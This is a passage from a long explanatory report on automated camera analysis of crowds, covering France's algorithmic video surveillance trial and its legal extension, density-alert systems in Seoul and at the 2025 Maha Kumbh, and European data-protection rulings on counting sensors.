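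"Crowd movement" has no such answer. A hundred people running from a sudden downpour and a hundred running from a man with a knife leave similar tracks. An operator who can see the rain can judge why people are running, but the rule covers only how they move. Raising the minimum speed would exclude more harmless rushes, but also a dangerous push through a crowd too tightly packed for anyone to run. Before measuring how well software detects crowd movements, somebody has to decide how many people must move, how fast and how suddenly, and another person could reasonably decide differently.

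Detecting wrong-way movement requires only a position and a direction, so it is similar to an ordinary line count. It works best where everyone is expected to walk in the same direction, as in a one-way station corridor, and does not apply to an open square, where people can walk in any direction.

The words "after a fall" make that event harder to detect, because the software must detect or infer the fall as well as recognize a person lying down. Many people at a festival sit or lie on the ground, and rough sleepers triggered the London alert for a person on the floor. In a crowd, bystanders' legs are likely to hide anyone who falls.

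### Four operators, two programs

Only four bodies used the software, and they could not choose between suppliers. The national contract assigned Wintics' program to the Paris police, SNCF and RATP, and Videtics' program to Cannes, the only municipality that took part. No one tested the software of ChapsVision, a third supplier on the contract. The last column of the table gives Dumont and de La Gontrie's count of how often an alert led staff to intervene on the ground.

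| Operator | Software | Where it was in use | Interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris police | Wintics | The Games, New Year's Eve, sports events and concerts | 1 |
| SNCF | Wintics | The Games, the torch relay, the Solidays festival, sports events and Christmas markets | 7 |
| RATP | Wintics | The Games, the Fête de la musique, Bastille Day, sports events and concerts | None listed |
| Cannes | Videtics | The film festival and the Christmas market | None listed |

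Together they ran the software 47 times, at about 30 events and 70 places, on some 800 cameras. This cost around €900,000. There was one intervention for every six deployments, at a cost of more than €110,000 per intervention. Most interventions involved people in forbidden areas, and a few involved abandoned objects.

Those figures may make the trial look worse than it was. Often an alert needs only a glance at the screen, and Dumont and de La Gontrie argue that an alert can help an operator even when nobody goes to the scene. But checking a false alarm takes time, so the value of the alerts depends on how many false alarms the operator has to check. If staff in a control room watch 50 cameras and each camera produces a false alarm every two hours, they have to dismiss 25 an hour.

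The timetable was tight. The decrees came out in August and October 2023, the ministry then had to run a national tender, and operators had about four months to calibrate the system before the Games. The Paris police held their first test on 3 March 2024, at a Depeche Mode concert. The law allowed the software only to secure qualifying events, so engineers could not tune cameras on ordinary days beforehand. An interior ministry official had to supervise the calibration throughout.

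The ministry also chose not to use drones or software that keeps learning from the images it processes, though the law allowed both. Excluding self-learning software meant that the programs could not improve by themselves from one event to the next, but Dumont and de La Gontrie accept that such software would have raised basic questions about the use of people's data.

The Games were a poor test of the software because the venues were full of police officers, soldiers, private guards and volunteers, who could see trouble without an alert. Apart from Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic sites where operators used the software were also fairly small. The Paris police kept their Olympic deployment small because they were short of equipment and experience. The Comité d'évaluation calls it a paradox that Parliament justified the trial by the exceptional risks of the Games, yet the software was more useful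 at everyday matches and concerts.

The Games allowed 29 days of operation, while other events rarely lasted more than two or three. Results improved where operators could return to the same place, as at the Stade de France and in Cannes. This gave supporters a practical argument for longer authorisations. But it also means the software works best when the same cameras analyse the same public place for months, which is what its opponents most want to prevent.

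### What worked and what didn't

The committee rated how accurately the software detected each event, and separately how much use the alerts were to the operators.

| Event | Detection | Operational value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion into a forbidden area | Broadly satisfactory | Clearest |
| Wrong-way movement | Broadly satisfactory | Clearest |
| Density | Broadly satisfactory | More limited |
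| Crowd movement | Uncertain | More limited |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | More limited |
| Weapons | Uneven; only Cannes tested it | No separate rating |
| Start of a fire | Very unsatisfactory | Limited to very uncertain |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |

The three events with the best results depend only on where people are, how many there are and which way they are going, all of which counting software already measures. For the others, the program has to recognise an object or a posture, or interpret a movement. An unattended bag, for instance, is abandoned only if its owner doesn't intend to come back.

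The software detected density well, but operators got limited use from it. This is probably partly because so many staff were at the Games, and an officer standing in a dense crowd doesn't need a camera to report it. An accurate reading is also useful only if someone can act on it, by closing an entrance or redirecting people. The committee stressed that the value of alerts in general depended on having enough staff to deal with them.

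Besides being vaguely defined, crowd movements were too rare for a trial of this size to show that the software would work in a stampede. The software produced very few alerts for them. Even if three genuine crowd movements had occurred and the software had caught all three, its true recall could still have been as low as 37%, because software with that recall would catch all three about one time in twenty.

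The software was worst at detecting falls, where alerts most clearly benefit the people the cameras are supposed to protect. Someone who has collapsed at a station needs help quickly, may be unable to call for it, and would probably welcome being noticed.

### Why there is no single accuracy figure

Precision is easier to measure, because an operator can mark each alert right or wrong. But the committee still found it hard to distinguish true positives from false ones. As in London, an alert could be correct but need no action, and one operator might record it as a success and another as a false alarm.

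Recall is harder to measure because it requires a list of the events the software missed, and compiling one for 800 cameras would mean watching a great deal of uneventful video. For common events such as wrong-way walking, staff could label a few hundred randomly chosen hours of video and compare their list with the alerts. A sample that size would probably contain no fires or stampedes, so the only practical way to test for those is to stage them.

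Differences in calibration also make it unreliable to compare alert counts between operators. Even with the same program, a large forbidden zone produces more alerts than a small one. The software performed differently in real conditions than during set-up, and it did not show operators what had triggered an alert, so false alerts were hard to diagnose.

The committee was only partly independent. Its chairman, Christian Vigouroux, and one group of members were independent, including people nominated by the CNIL and the Academy of Technologies. A second group represented the police, SNCF, RATP and other users. The operators supplied the statistics from their own tests. Committee members visited control rooms and questioned the staff who used the software, but early in the Games the Paris police failed to tell them in time about some of the sites, including the Palace of Versailles. The bad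 results are therefore more credible than the good ones, since the operators all wanted to keep the system and had no reason to exaggerate its failures.

### The argument over civil liberties

The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the trial, as it stood, did not infringe civil liberties in its design or operation. It found that operators had broadly followed the procedures and that the software had been used to detect only the permitted events. The CNIL carried out six inspections during the Games and three more that took place afterwards or concerned past uses. Its cases were still open in February 2025, but it told the senators that operators had generally kept to the uses the law allowed.

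The committee found that the public had not been sufficiently informed overall. At the start of the Games, the Paris police used the software for five days before publishing the order that authorised it. They blamed the delay on an internal mistake. The committee was also struck by how little contact the operators had received from the public. This is weak evidence of consent, because many of the people on camera may not have known about the software.

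La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, opposes software that analyses behaviour in public to pick out people who may be "suspicious". Its *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) accuses the government of a strategy of small steps, in which each limited trial makes the next one seem normal and nobody ever holds a real debate on whether to have the technology. Neither better signs nor more accurate software would answer this objection, and more accurate software might strengthen it, because a system that works is harder to remove.

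The committee's finding and La Quadrature's objection can both be right, because the committee judged one trial under one set of rules, while La Quadrature is mostly worried about what the trial could lead to. The committee discussed the fear that it was a first step towards more intrusive systems, but left politicians to decide whether to drop, extend or keep the software.

La Quadrature also argues that officials interpret the legal test loosely. Prefects have treated Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches as particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm. These decisions have some basis, since terrorists have attacked large concerts, but they also show that the test covers a good deal of ordinary public life.

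The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a long-established human rights association, also opposes the technology, and both groups gave evidence to the committee. In its analysis of the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, LDH (2025) quotes a passage on private security guards from an opinion of 14 October 2025 by the national human rights commission, the CNCDH. The commission objected to the guards' growing power to control access to public space, partly because people would get used to seeing them in place of police, which is the same small-steps argument made about the software.

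In June 2024, the commission had warned that operators could develop automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a computer recommends, and carry out the software's suggestions instead of checking them. The trial showed little sign of this, since staff rarely intervened. But people have good reason to distrust a program that is often wrong, so the risk may grow as the alerts improve.

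Dumont and de La Gontrie considered the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial with better training, better public information and clearer evaluation. They also suggested letting operators choose and adjust their own software, testing the system beyond sporting and cultural events, and allowing municipal staff other than police officers to use it. All four operators had asked for the system to continue.

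Whether "too limited to judge" is a reason to continue depends on who has the burden of proof. It is reasonable to repeat a short, badly timed trial of an ordinary tool, but if the software restricts everybody's privacy, the state should first show that it needs it, and eight interventions do not show that. The senators' answer would be convincing if the next trial were designed to settle the question, with agreed definitions, staged emergencies and a count of missed events. Extending the trial under the old arrangements would mostly produce more figures of the same kind.

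### From 2025 to 2030

The trial expired on 31 March 2025, and the first attempt to extend it failed. Parliament had added an extension to a bill on transport security, but on 24 April the Constitutional Council struck it out because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. The Council was enforcing a rule about amendments and did not find the software unconstitutional. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cites the ruling in a submission to the Council on another law.

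The trial remained lapsed for almost a year. During debate on the Winter Games bill, a deputy told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that preparations for the 2024 Games had run short of time, and gave the video software as one of two examples. The law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Games then revived the trial until 31 December 2027. This is more than two years before the Games, so the government would need new approval from Parliament to use the software during them.

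Within months, the measure returned in a new bill, known as RIPOST from the initials of its French title, which promised "immediate responses" to public disorder. The Sénat (2026) debated the bill in May, including article 19, which according to its title would extend and widen the trial. In the lower house, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues proposed deleting the article in *Amendement n°CL318*, arguing that the evaluations had shown the system to be ineffective. The law committee adopted their amendment.

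The joint committee of the two houses restored article 19 in its version of the bill, which the Assemblée nationale (2026) published with the record of its 21 July sitting. On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported. The law then appeared in the official gazette, according to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026). Article 19 of the bill became article 50 of the law.

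The socialist deputies overstated their case, since the committee had found the software satisfactory for three of eight events. But supporters had no new evaluation to cite. The RIPOST text changes the year in the evaluation paragraph from 2027 to 2030, so Parliament appears to have extended the revived trial before anyone had to report on it.

### The law in December 2026

Live analysis is now lawful until 31 December 2030. Its purpose is still to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people, and face recognition is still banned. The main change is that operators may use live analysis at events and also in and around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to these risks, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister sets the list of these places.

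| Where | How long an authorisation lasts |
| --- | --- |
| Events, their surroundings and the transport serving them | One month, renewable |
| Listed places at risk because of exceptional circumstances | As long as the circumstances are likely to last, up to three months, renewable |
| Listed places at permanent risk | As long as the authorisation for the cameras themselves |
| Cameras on drones | As long as the authorisation for the drone cameras |

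La Quadrature du Net describes the new limit as three months, renewable for as long as the threat persists, and warns that this could make surveillance almost permanent. The joint committee's text goes further for places at permanent risk, where it requires no three-monthly renewal. It writes the Constitutional Council's 2023 condition into the law by requiring the authorities to suspend an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold, but it is hard to see when those conditions would cease to hold for a place the minister has listed as permanently at risk.

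The change partly solves the calibration problem, since engineers can now adjust a camera over months instead of days. It also weakens limits that the Constitutional Council relied on in 2023, namely the restriction to certain events and the short duration of authorisations.

La Quadrature's prediction has been largely accurate so far. The trial was meant to last less than two years and cover events held around the time of one Olympic Games, but it now runs to 2030 and can cover a building all year. This is not function creep, because Parliament approved each change and the stated purpose has hardly changed.

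One of the small steps failed when the joint committee rejected an amendment by the deputy Paul Midy to legalise software that analyses shoppers' movements in supermarkets. La Quadrature reports that many shops use it anyway. Jusquiame (2026), in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, reports that Toulouse tried a controversial analysis program, and quotes an assurance that face recognition is ready to identify a person from a photograph, live, as they pass a street camera, if the law ever allows it in an extreme case such as terrorism.

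In September 2026, the minister's list of places and the choice of suppliers were still unknown. La Quadrature was also asking whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed.

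## Crowd-crush warnings in Seoul and at the Maha Kumbh

Operators in France's trial got limited use even from good density readings. The case for counting is much stronger where a crowd could crush people, because tight packing is what kills them and density measures that danger almost directly. Seoul built a network of density-detecting cameras after a crush killed 159 people in its Itaewon nightlife district on 29 October 2022. The Indian state of Uttar Pradesh used AI cameras at the 2025 Maha Kumbh, a Hindu pilgrimage in Prayagraj, but a crush still killed dozens of people there.

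### How packing becomes dangerous

Crowd density, walking speed and the width of a passage together determine how many people get through each second:

flow = density × speed × width

People slow down as they lose space, so a denser crowd increases the flow only up to a point. WA Health (2022), Western Australia's health department, puts normal walking speed at 1.5 metres per second, falling to under 0.5 when there are four people per square metre. Above six people per square metre, it warns, people often lose control and fall, or the crowd lifts them off the ground. British guidance recommends that a level exit route carry at most 82 people a minute for each metre of width, according to *The Impact of Crowd Composition on Egress Performance* (2020). In *Static crowd density (general)*, the crowd-safety specialist Keith Still gives an upper limit of five people per square metre for standing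 areas.

Victims of a crush often die because they can't breathe. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012) attributes the 21 deaths at the 2010 Love Parade music festival in Duisburg, Germany, to suffocation and rejects panic as the explanation. At about seven people per square metre, pushes pass from body to body and add up, and nobody can choose where to go.

In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen analysed video of pilgrims at Mina, near Mecca, recorded before a fatal crush on 12 January 2006. Where local density passed six people per square metre, the flow dropped to a third or less. People then arrived faster than they could leave, so the crowd became denser.

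No single density separates safe crowds from fatal ones. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed more than 5,000 people in a square in Pamplona, Spain, before the opening of the San Fermín festival. The average density reached nearly six people per square metre, with local peaks of nine, yet they describe the crowd as safe. Body size also matters, and because the average differs between countries, Helbing and his co-authors had to rescale their densities to match a standard curve.

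### Three minutes in an alley

An alley 4 metres wide and 40 metres long, roughly the size of the one in Itaewon, has an area of 160 square metres. If it holds two people per square metre, all walking the same way at 0.625 metres per second, the flow is 2 × 0.625 × 4 = 5 people per second, or 300 a minute. That is just under the British maximum of 328 a minute for this width.

Now a queue outside a club partly blocks the far end, and only 200 people a minute get out. Those at the back can't see the queue, so 300 a minute keep coming in.

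| Minutes after the blockage | People in the alley | People per square metre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 320 | 2 |
| 3.2 | 640 | 4 |
| 4.8 | 800 | 5 |
| 8 | 1,120 | 7 |

An alarm set at five people per square metre gives staff just over three minutes before the density reaches seven, while one set at four gives them nearly five minutes. In a real crowd they would have less time, because the flow out of the alley would keep falling as people packed together.

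Missed detections also shorten the warning. If the software finds only three in four people, an alarm set at five people per square metre goes off when the true density is 6.7, which leaves about half a minute of warning. The size of the measured area matters just as much. If 18 square metres of the alley hold ten people per square metre and the rest holds three, the average is only 3.8 and no alarm goes off. As a rule of thumb, Helbing and his colleagues put the highest local density at about twice the average.

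They therefore recommend watching how a crowd moves as well as how dense it is. Their measure, which they call "pressure", is

pressure = density × variance of velocity

and it is high when a packed crowd lurches about instead of moving steadily. At Mina, the accident began about ten minutes after this figure passed 0.02 per second squared. More than half an hour before the accident, the average flow had dropped below 0.8 people per metre of width per second, and stop-and-go waves were visible in speeded-up video.

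In Pamplona, Gu and colleagues found that at about four people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together in slow loops, each lasting about 18 seconds. They found the same motion in footage from the Love Parade. Software can measure this motion from raw images without detecting individuals, which avoids the problem of people being hidden from the camera. But the Pamplona crowd moved this way in every year they filmed, and the festival went ahead safely. An alarm based on this motion alone would have gone off each time, so staff would still have to judge which warnings to act on.

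### Eleven calls before the crush

The Itaewon alley connected two busy streets, and people entered it from both ends. *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster* (Liang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) simulated the two streams colliding and estimated an average density of 7.57 people per square metre during the crush, with a maximum of 9.95. Phone network data showed more than 38,000 people in the neighbourhood, over three times the average for that month.

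The first emergency call came at 18:34, three hours and 41 minutes before the first report of people being crushed. In transcripts published by Reuters, the caller said that people walking up from the station were meeting people coming down, a queue for a club was blocking both, and nobody was directing them. The caller asked police to let people out before letting more in. Ten more callers gave similar warnings by 22:11. When a caller at 21:10 said the whole street was dangerous, the operator asked for the name of a shop. One caller offered to send a video, and another asked police to make the street one-way.

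A camera would have added little to that first call, because the caller gave the place, the cause and the remedy, and a density reading gives only the place. Police lacked a plan and enough officers to carry one out. According to Liang and colleagues, the agencies correctly expected a larger crowd and more emergency calls, but planned mainly for illegal and unruly behaviour. The Vibes reports that police sent 137 officers to Itaewon and 6,500 to a protest of about 25,000 people across town. Officers went to the station exits after some of the calls, but the local police chief did not order all available staff to the scene until 22:18. A special commission has since confirmed that the command structure was poor and orders were slow to get through, according to Seoul Shinmun's *이태원 구조 도왔던 아들… 4년간 트라우마 겪다 세상 등져* (2026).

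Unlike a phone call, an automatic alert can reach every control room at once and doesn't depend on an operator understanding a frightened caller in a noisy street.

### What Seoul built

In October 2023, Seoul announced 909 cameras with software that counts the people in view (Daum, *Seoul to implement alert system to manage overcrowded areas*, 2023). Three years later it had 1,094, including 361 in the 14 areas where it expected Halloween crowds (Kim Han-bin, *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리*, 2026). When density reaches five to six people per square metre, which the city classes as "serious", the system automatically alerts the control rooms of the city, the district, the police and the fire service. *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures* (Lee, 2026) describes the alert as the signal to start dispersing the crowd.

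That threshold is late by the standards of crowd research, since it is at or above Still's limit for a standing crowd and above the density at which the Pamplona crowd began to sway. Districts can respond earlier. Mapo, which includes the Hongdae nightlife area, wrote a manual under which staff watch the cameras more closely at two to three people per square metre. At four to five, the district calls out its standby team and informs the police and fire service.

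Yongsan, the district that includes Itaewon, used four crowd-management levels in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Yongsan District Implements Four-Stage Crowd Management for a Safe Halloween in Itaewon* (2025) lists the actions each level triggers.

| Level | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Smooth | None listed |
| Caution | Staff encourage people to keep right in some sections |
| Congestion | Staff separate people entering and leaving Itaewon Station |
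| Severe congestion | Officials consider emergency texts, advising people to disperse and having trains skip the station |

At the highest level, an alert only obliges officials to consider the strongest measures. This discretion is reasonable, since having trains skip a station could strand thousands of people, but the system still depends on somebody making a decision within minutes.

Several changes since 2022 concern who makes that decision. The Halloween crowd in Itaewon had no organiser, and national law now requires the local government to draw up a safety plan for festivals without one. Choi Hyun-ho (2026) reports in *이태원 참사 4년…서울시·자치구 대응 어떻게 달라졌나* that a city ordinance passed two months after the disaster lets the mayor ask the police to restrict movement and ask subway operators to skip stations. Before the disaster, Yongsan district's night duty desk monitored emergencies alongside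 its other work. In May 2023 the district opened a separate control room that runs around the clock, and hired eight people to staff it in pairs.

### Halloween with the cameras on

The best-documented intervention took place in Hongdae in the early hours of 29 October 2023. About 50,000 people had gathered, twice the usual number for that hour. Display boards and loudspeakers connected to the crowd software repeatedly announced the "caution" stage, but people kept arriving. District officials then met the police and fire service, closed the club area's roads to vehicles and opened extra walking space.

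The Asia Business Daily's *Halloween Late Night 50,000 Gathered in Hongdae* credits the software with preventing accidents, but the account comes from the district. The district also used 550 metres of fencing, separate station exits for people arriving and leaving, and 1,710 staff over three days. The software probably prompted the meeting, but its announcements alone didn't stop people from coming.

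Extra walking space can also make a crowd more dangerous. In 2022, the authorities let people walk on the roadway south of the Itaewon alley from 18:30, and Liang and colleagues believe this sent more people into the alley. A density reading for the road would have fallen while the danger in the alley grew.

On Halloween 2025, about 110,000 people visited Hongdae between 9 and 11 p.m., according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hongdae Draws 110,000, Returning to Pre-Disaster Levels* (2025). Signs flashed "Very Crowded" in red. People in costume stopped for photographs, and several times the crowd behind them surged forward. In Itaewon, at 10:20 p.m., officials closed the alley where the disaster had happened, and from 11 p.m. trains did not stop at the station. One person there hurt an ankle. The night was not a hard test of these measures, because Itaewon's crowd was fairly small, with about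 11,000 people around the station at 10:30, and rain after midnight sent many people home.

The Korea Times' *Up to 125,000 gather in Seoul's Hongdae area on Halloween* (2026) gives 120,000 to 125,000 people in Hongdae at 10 p.m. on Halloween 2026, a Saturday. Kim Ye-ji (2026) reports in *장갑차·탐지견까지 동원…핼러윈 이태원·홍대 '인파와의 전쟁'* that Itaewon had 32,000 to 34,000 people by 11 p.m. and that trains again skipped the station. These totals come from the city's real-time data, which estimates crowds from phone signals rather than cameras.

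The Itaewon figure is not far below the 38,000 of 2022, although the two may cover slightly different areas. Neither news report mentions a crush. The number of people in a neighbourhood is therefore a poor measure of danger. Unlike in 2022, the main road was closed to cars in 2026, and one-way lanes were planned for the narrow streets. Police put 370 officers on the main bar street and the six sloping alleys that lead to it. They also treated every emergency call about crowding as urgent, which would have helped in 2022 even without cameras.

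Nobody can separate the cameras' effect from that of the city's other changes. The accounts of these nights don't report the total number of alerts or false alarms, or whether a camera alert led to the alley's closure or the skipped stops. Seoul could partly resolve this by publishing the time of each alert, the density measured and what staff did next.

Staff are also expensive. The city planned to deploy 3,271 people for Halloween 2026. The authorities and BTS's company deployed 15,500 for the band's comeback concert in Seoul in March 2026, and critics worried about the cost and about gaps in emergency cover elsewhere, according to Daum's *Seoul police chief defends heavy crowd control measures for BTS's comeback performance*. Reliable density readings could help a city decide when it can safely send fewer people, but officials are reluctant to be the first to try this.

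### Counting pilgrims at the Maha Kumbh

The Maha Kumbh ran for 45 days from 13 January 2025 at the confluence of the Ganges and Yamuna rivers. Officials installed about 2,700 cameras, some 300 of them with AI software, and staff in a central control room watched for dangerous crowding.

The same system helped to produce the attendance figures. Before the festival, officials described combining camera headcounts with estimates of how long pilgrims stayed, based partly on wristbands and a phone app. The arithmetic behind such a method is

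visits = average number present × hours open ÷ average stay in hours

If an average of one million people are present over 24 hours and each stays six hours, there are four million visits. If the stay is estimated at three hours, the estimate for the same crowd rises to eight million. Estimates that rely on tracking tend to be too high because broken tracks shorten the measured stays.

The state government announced more than 660 million visits, a number equal to nearly half of India's population. Anyone who came on three days could be counted three times, so the number of individuals was certainly lower. Officials gave a figure of about 76 million for 29 January, the main bathing day, which averages 53,000 arrivals a minute over 24 hours. At the British maximum of 82 people a minute per metre of width, those arrivals would have filled routes with a combined width of about 650 metres for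 the whole day, and the people leaving would have needed the same width again. The site was huge, so this doesn't prove the figure false, but nobody outside the government can check it without published counts from each route. The government also had reason to prefer a high number, since it promoted the festival as the largest gathering in history.

Density readings don't depend on these totals, so a camera can correctly measure crowding on one stretch of riverbank even if the attendance figure is far too high.

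### The night of 29 January

Between one and two in the morning on the main bathing day, pilgrims were crowding towards the confluence, the holiest place to bathe. Others were already waiting on the bank for the auspicious hour, many of them asleep. According to the police, the crowd broke through a barrier and trampled the people on the ground. A second crush followed within hours elsewhere on the site.

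Police announced 30 deaths and 60 injuries that evening. The official toll later rose to 37, while a BBC investigation counted at least 82 deaths.

It is unclear from the police account whether the software raised an alert in time, but at least one official saw the danger without it. In a video that circulated afterwards, a senior administrator with a loudspeaker urges the pilgrims lying on the bank to get up and bathe because a stampede is possible. He knew why they were lying there and that the crowd behind them might surge forward. A camera over the sleepers would probably have shown a lower density than in the crowd behind the barrier, since a person lying down takes up more ground than one standing, and it could not have measured how much force the barrier would withstand.

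Knowing why people had come also mattered, because their reasons affected how willing they were to go elsewhere. There were bathing places along many kilometres of river, and the authorities asked pilgrims to use the nearest one. But people who had travelled for days to bathe at the confluence at a particular hour had a strong reason to keep going. In Hongdae, by contrast, someone who finds a street too crowded can go to another bar.

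After the crush, the state banned vehicles from the festival site, cancelled VIP passes and made routes one-way. Saudi Arabia had made similar changes after the 2006 crush at Mina. According to Helbing and colleagues, these included automated counting of pilgrims, a redesigned plaza, one-way streets and a timetable for groups. The next pilgrimage passed safely, which shows that the changes worked together that year, but not how much the counting contributed. Another crush during the 2015 pilgrimage killed more than 2,400 people, by some reports.

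### Crowd safety and policing

In Seoul, police combine crowd safety and ordinary policing in the same operation. The Korea Times' *Police to deploy 7,800 personnel nationwide for crowd safety during Halloween* (2026) reports that officers could restrict entry when density became dangerous, and would also stop and search people for replica guns and illegal police costumes. In Itaewon, a police special unit patrolled with explosives dogs and an armoured vehicle. Police can do all of this without a density camera, and the reports don't describe them using the software to choose whom to search.

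Access to the video is a larger concern. During the brief period of martial law in December 2024, the military viewed Seoul's CCTV extensively, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Oh Se-hoon, on 'Viewing Martial Law Troops' CCTV,' Says "Discussing Arrangement Measures"*. The article covers the city's cameras in general and doesn't establish whether the military viewed footage from the crowd cameras. Soldiers could have used density readings to see where people were gathering, but they would have needed the video to identify them.

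The software would work the same way at a protest as on Halloween. A large rally can also become dangerously crowded, so switching the cameras off there would also be risky. A city could instead send police the crowd density and withhold the video unless an alert goes off. At the Maha Kumbh, by contrast, officials promoted face recognition as a way to find both missing pilgrims and wanted people.

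## When European law treats a count as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers the making of a count but usually not what a city does with it afterwards. The law protects personal data, which is information about anyone who could be identified by means that others are reasonably likely to use. A clear image of a passer-by meets that definition, so the GDPR applies when a camera films people to count them, even if the result identifies nobody, such as a reading of five people per square metre. A monthly total of passers-by normally isn't personal data.

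### Twelve seconds in a square

When a European city uses a counting sensor in a public square, the GDPR applies from the first frame in which a person appears, because collecting personal data counts as processing it. Before switching the sensor on, the city needs a specific purpose and one of the regulation's six legal bases. Consent is impractical because nobody can ask everyone who walks past. Cities usually rely on a task in the public interest, and private companies on their legitimate interests. When police analyse video to fight crime, a separate EU directive applies.

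The city also has to show that it needs the camera. *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), a legal summary by the French data protection regulator, CNIL, tells operators to consider whether a less intrusive method would do and how well the software performs, so poor recall is a legal problem as well as a practical one. The city must tell the woman that software analyses the images, because she can't see that for herself. If it monitors public places on a large scale, it must also assess the risks in writing beforehand.

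If the software tracks a pedestrian as "person 47", her track is personal data for as long as the images exist, as are the images themselves, because someone who knows her could recognise her in them. A city may extract only the data its purpose requires, and counting people who cross a line doesn't require an embedding of their appearance.

The sensor may discard the images within milliseconds. The CNIL lists almost immediate deletion among the safeguards an operator can build in, so deletion helps a city comply with the law but does not exempt the city from it. A CNIL guide for local authorities (2024) sets a normal limit of one month for keeping street video.

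If the only record kept of a passer-by is one more crossing in an hourly total, the GDPR doesn't apply to that total unless someone can identify that person from it. A more detailed count can sometimes identify someone. For example, if a sensor reports every minute from a lane with a single house, a "1" at 5.40 every weekday morning shows when someone there leaves for work. The city could avoid this by reporting hourly totals and withholding very small ones.

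The GDPR also limits reuse of personal data. An operator who wants to use it for a second purpose generally needs consent, a law that allows it, or a good case that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The GDPR presumes that statistical use is compatible if the operator takes proper safeguards. A city can therefore add counting to a security camera more easily than security alerts to a counting camera. Police can still demand existing footage under criminal procedure law, so the surest protection against function creep like San Diego's is to store no footage.

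### What France allows

The CNIL calls cameras "augmented" when software analyses their images automatically. In its 2022 position, summarised in English in *CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces*, the CNIL recommended using them as little as possible and warned that they could make analysing everyone in public seem normal. The legal authority a camera needs depends on its purpose. The first and last examples in the table come from the CNIL, and the middle one is an illustration.

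| Purpose | What it needs in France | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policing | An act of Parliament | Live alerts for illegal parking or a gathering |
| Other live uses to which people can't effectively object | A regulation or local authority act that sets aside the right to object | Sending cleaners to a market as soon as it fills up |
| Statistics | No special law, if the output is anonymous and nobody acts on it immediately | Counting the pedestrians, lorries, bikes and scooters that use an area |

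The CNIL gives the borderline example of a metro operator that counts passengers and displays which carriages are emptiest. This qualifies as statistics, even though the counting is live, because it only informs people. If the same number went to a control room so that staff could close an entrance at once, the purpose would be operational. Crowd-crush warnings have the strongest safety justification of any use of counting, yet in France they need more legal authority than a study of where to put benches. The French Olympic law provides that authority for density alerts, but only at the events and places it covers.

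In another CNIL example, a French town may not run software on its street security cameras to detect and respond to illegal dumping unless a law authorises it. San José did something similar from city vehicles under rules it wrote itself.

### Why a passer-by can hardly object

When an operator relies on the public interest or its own legitimate interests, the GDPR gives people a right to object "at any time". For street cameras this right is mostly theoretical, because people are filmed before they can object and the software has no way to skip them. Suppliers and others proposed letting people opt out with a gesture or a distinctive piece of clothing, but the CNIL found this too great a burden, according to IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*. A more convenient method could easily be worse, because the camera would have to recognise a person each time to leave them out of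 every future count.

Under French law, an operator may exclude the right to object to a statistical count if objections would make the results unreliable, or if the available ways of objecting would be more intrusive than the count. For non-statistical purposes other than policing, the CNIL accepts that a local authority can set the right aside by its own act, within its powers, if the act justifies the decision and includes safeguards. This is more open than installing cameras without a vote, but it lets the body that wants the cameras remove the right to object.

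### Decisions on French cameras

Cities must inform people even when they use video analysis only to compile statistics, and not all do. CNIL inspected eight municipalities and gave six of them formal notice over video analysis software, according to its *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024). Some of the eight compiled statistics, which the law allows, but did not always inform people properly. Others had software that detected suspected offences or events such as gatherings in real time, which the law generally does not allow.

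The most important ruling since then concerns Nice, which had used software to analyse images from cameras at school entrances during school hours. In May 2025 the CNIL issued a formal opinion that current legislation did not permit this, and the city asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul it. On 30 January 2026 the court sided with the CNIL, holding in *Nice* that the law permits video surveillance in public spaces but does not authorise algorithms to analyse the images systematically and automatically.

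The Conseil d'État notes that the CNIL had asked Nice for a risk assessment of two functions, "line crossing" and "intrusion zone". Software can use the same geometry to count people crossing a line or standing in an area. The CNIL allows counts made with existing security cameras, but the court's statement, read literally, could cover them. The case was about monitoring school entrances rather than statistics, so the statement probably doesn't extend to those counts, but a city that counts with separate sensors faces less legal risk.

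The CNIL has also applied the test of necessity indoors. Its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes cameras that tobacconists used to estimate customers' ages. The CNIL found the cameras neither necessary nor proportionate, because tobacconists still have to ask for proof of age. Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025) adds that customers had to submit to facial analysis to buy something, so they had no real way to object.

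### Enschede's phone counts

Dutch authorities have disagreed about whether a count involved personal data. In 2017, the city of Enschede decided to measure how busy its centre was. Its contractor installed sensors in the shopping streets that picked up Wi-Fi signals from passing phones and gave each phone a code. Counting the codes near a sensor at one moment shows how busy the street is. But the Dutch IT news site Computable explains that if the codes stay the same, comparing them across sensors over time shows where each phone went.

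The data protection authority fined the city €600,000. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2021) concluded that the city had processed phone users' personal data without a legal basis. According to Enforcement Tracker, the city replied that it had never intended to follow anyone, but the authority considered the breach serious even if unintentional. Computable reported after the fine that passers-by had been followed as well as counted, and that the data were poorly anonymised, kept too long and traceable to profiles of individual people.

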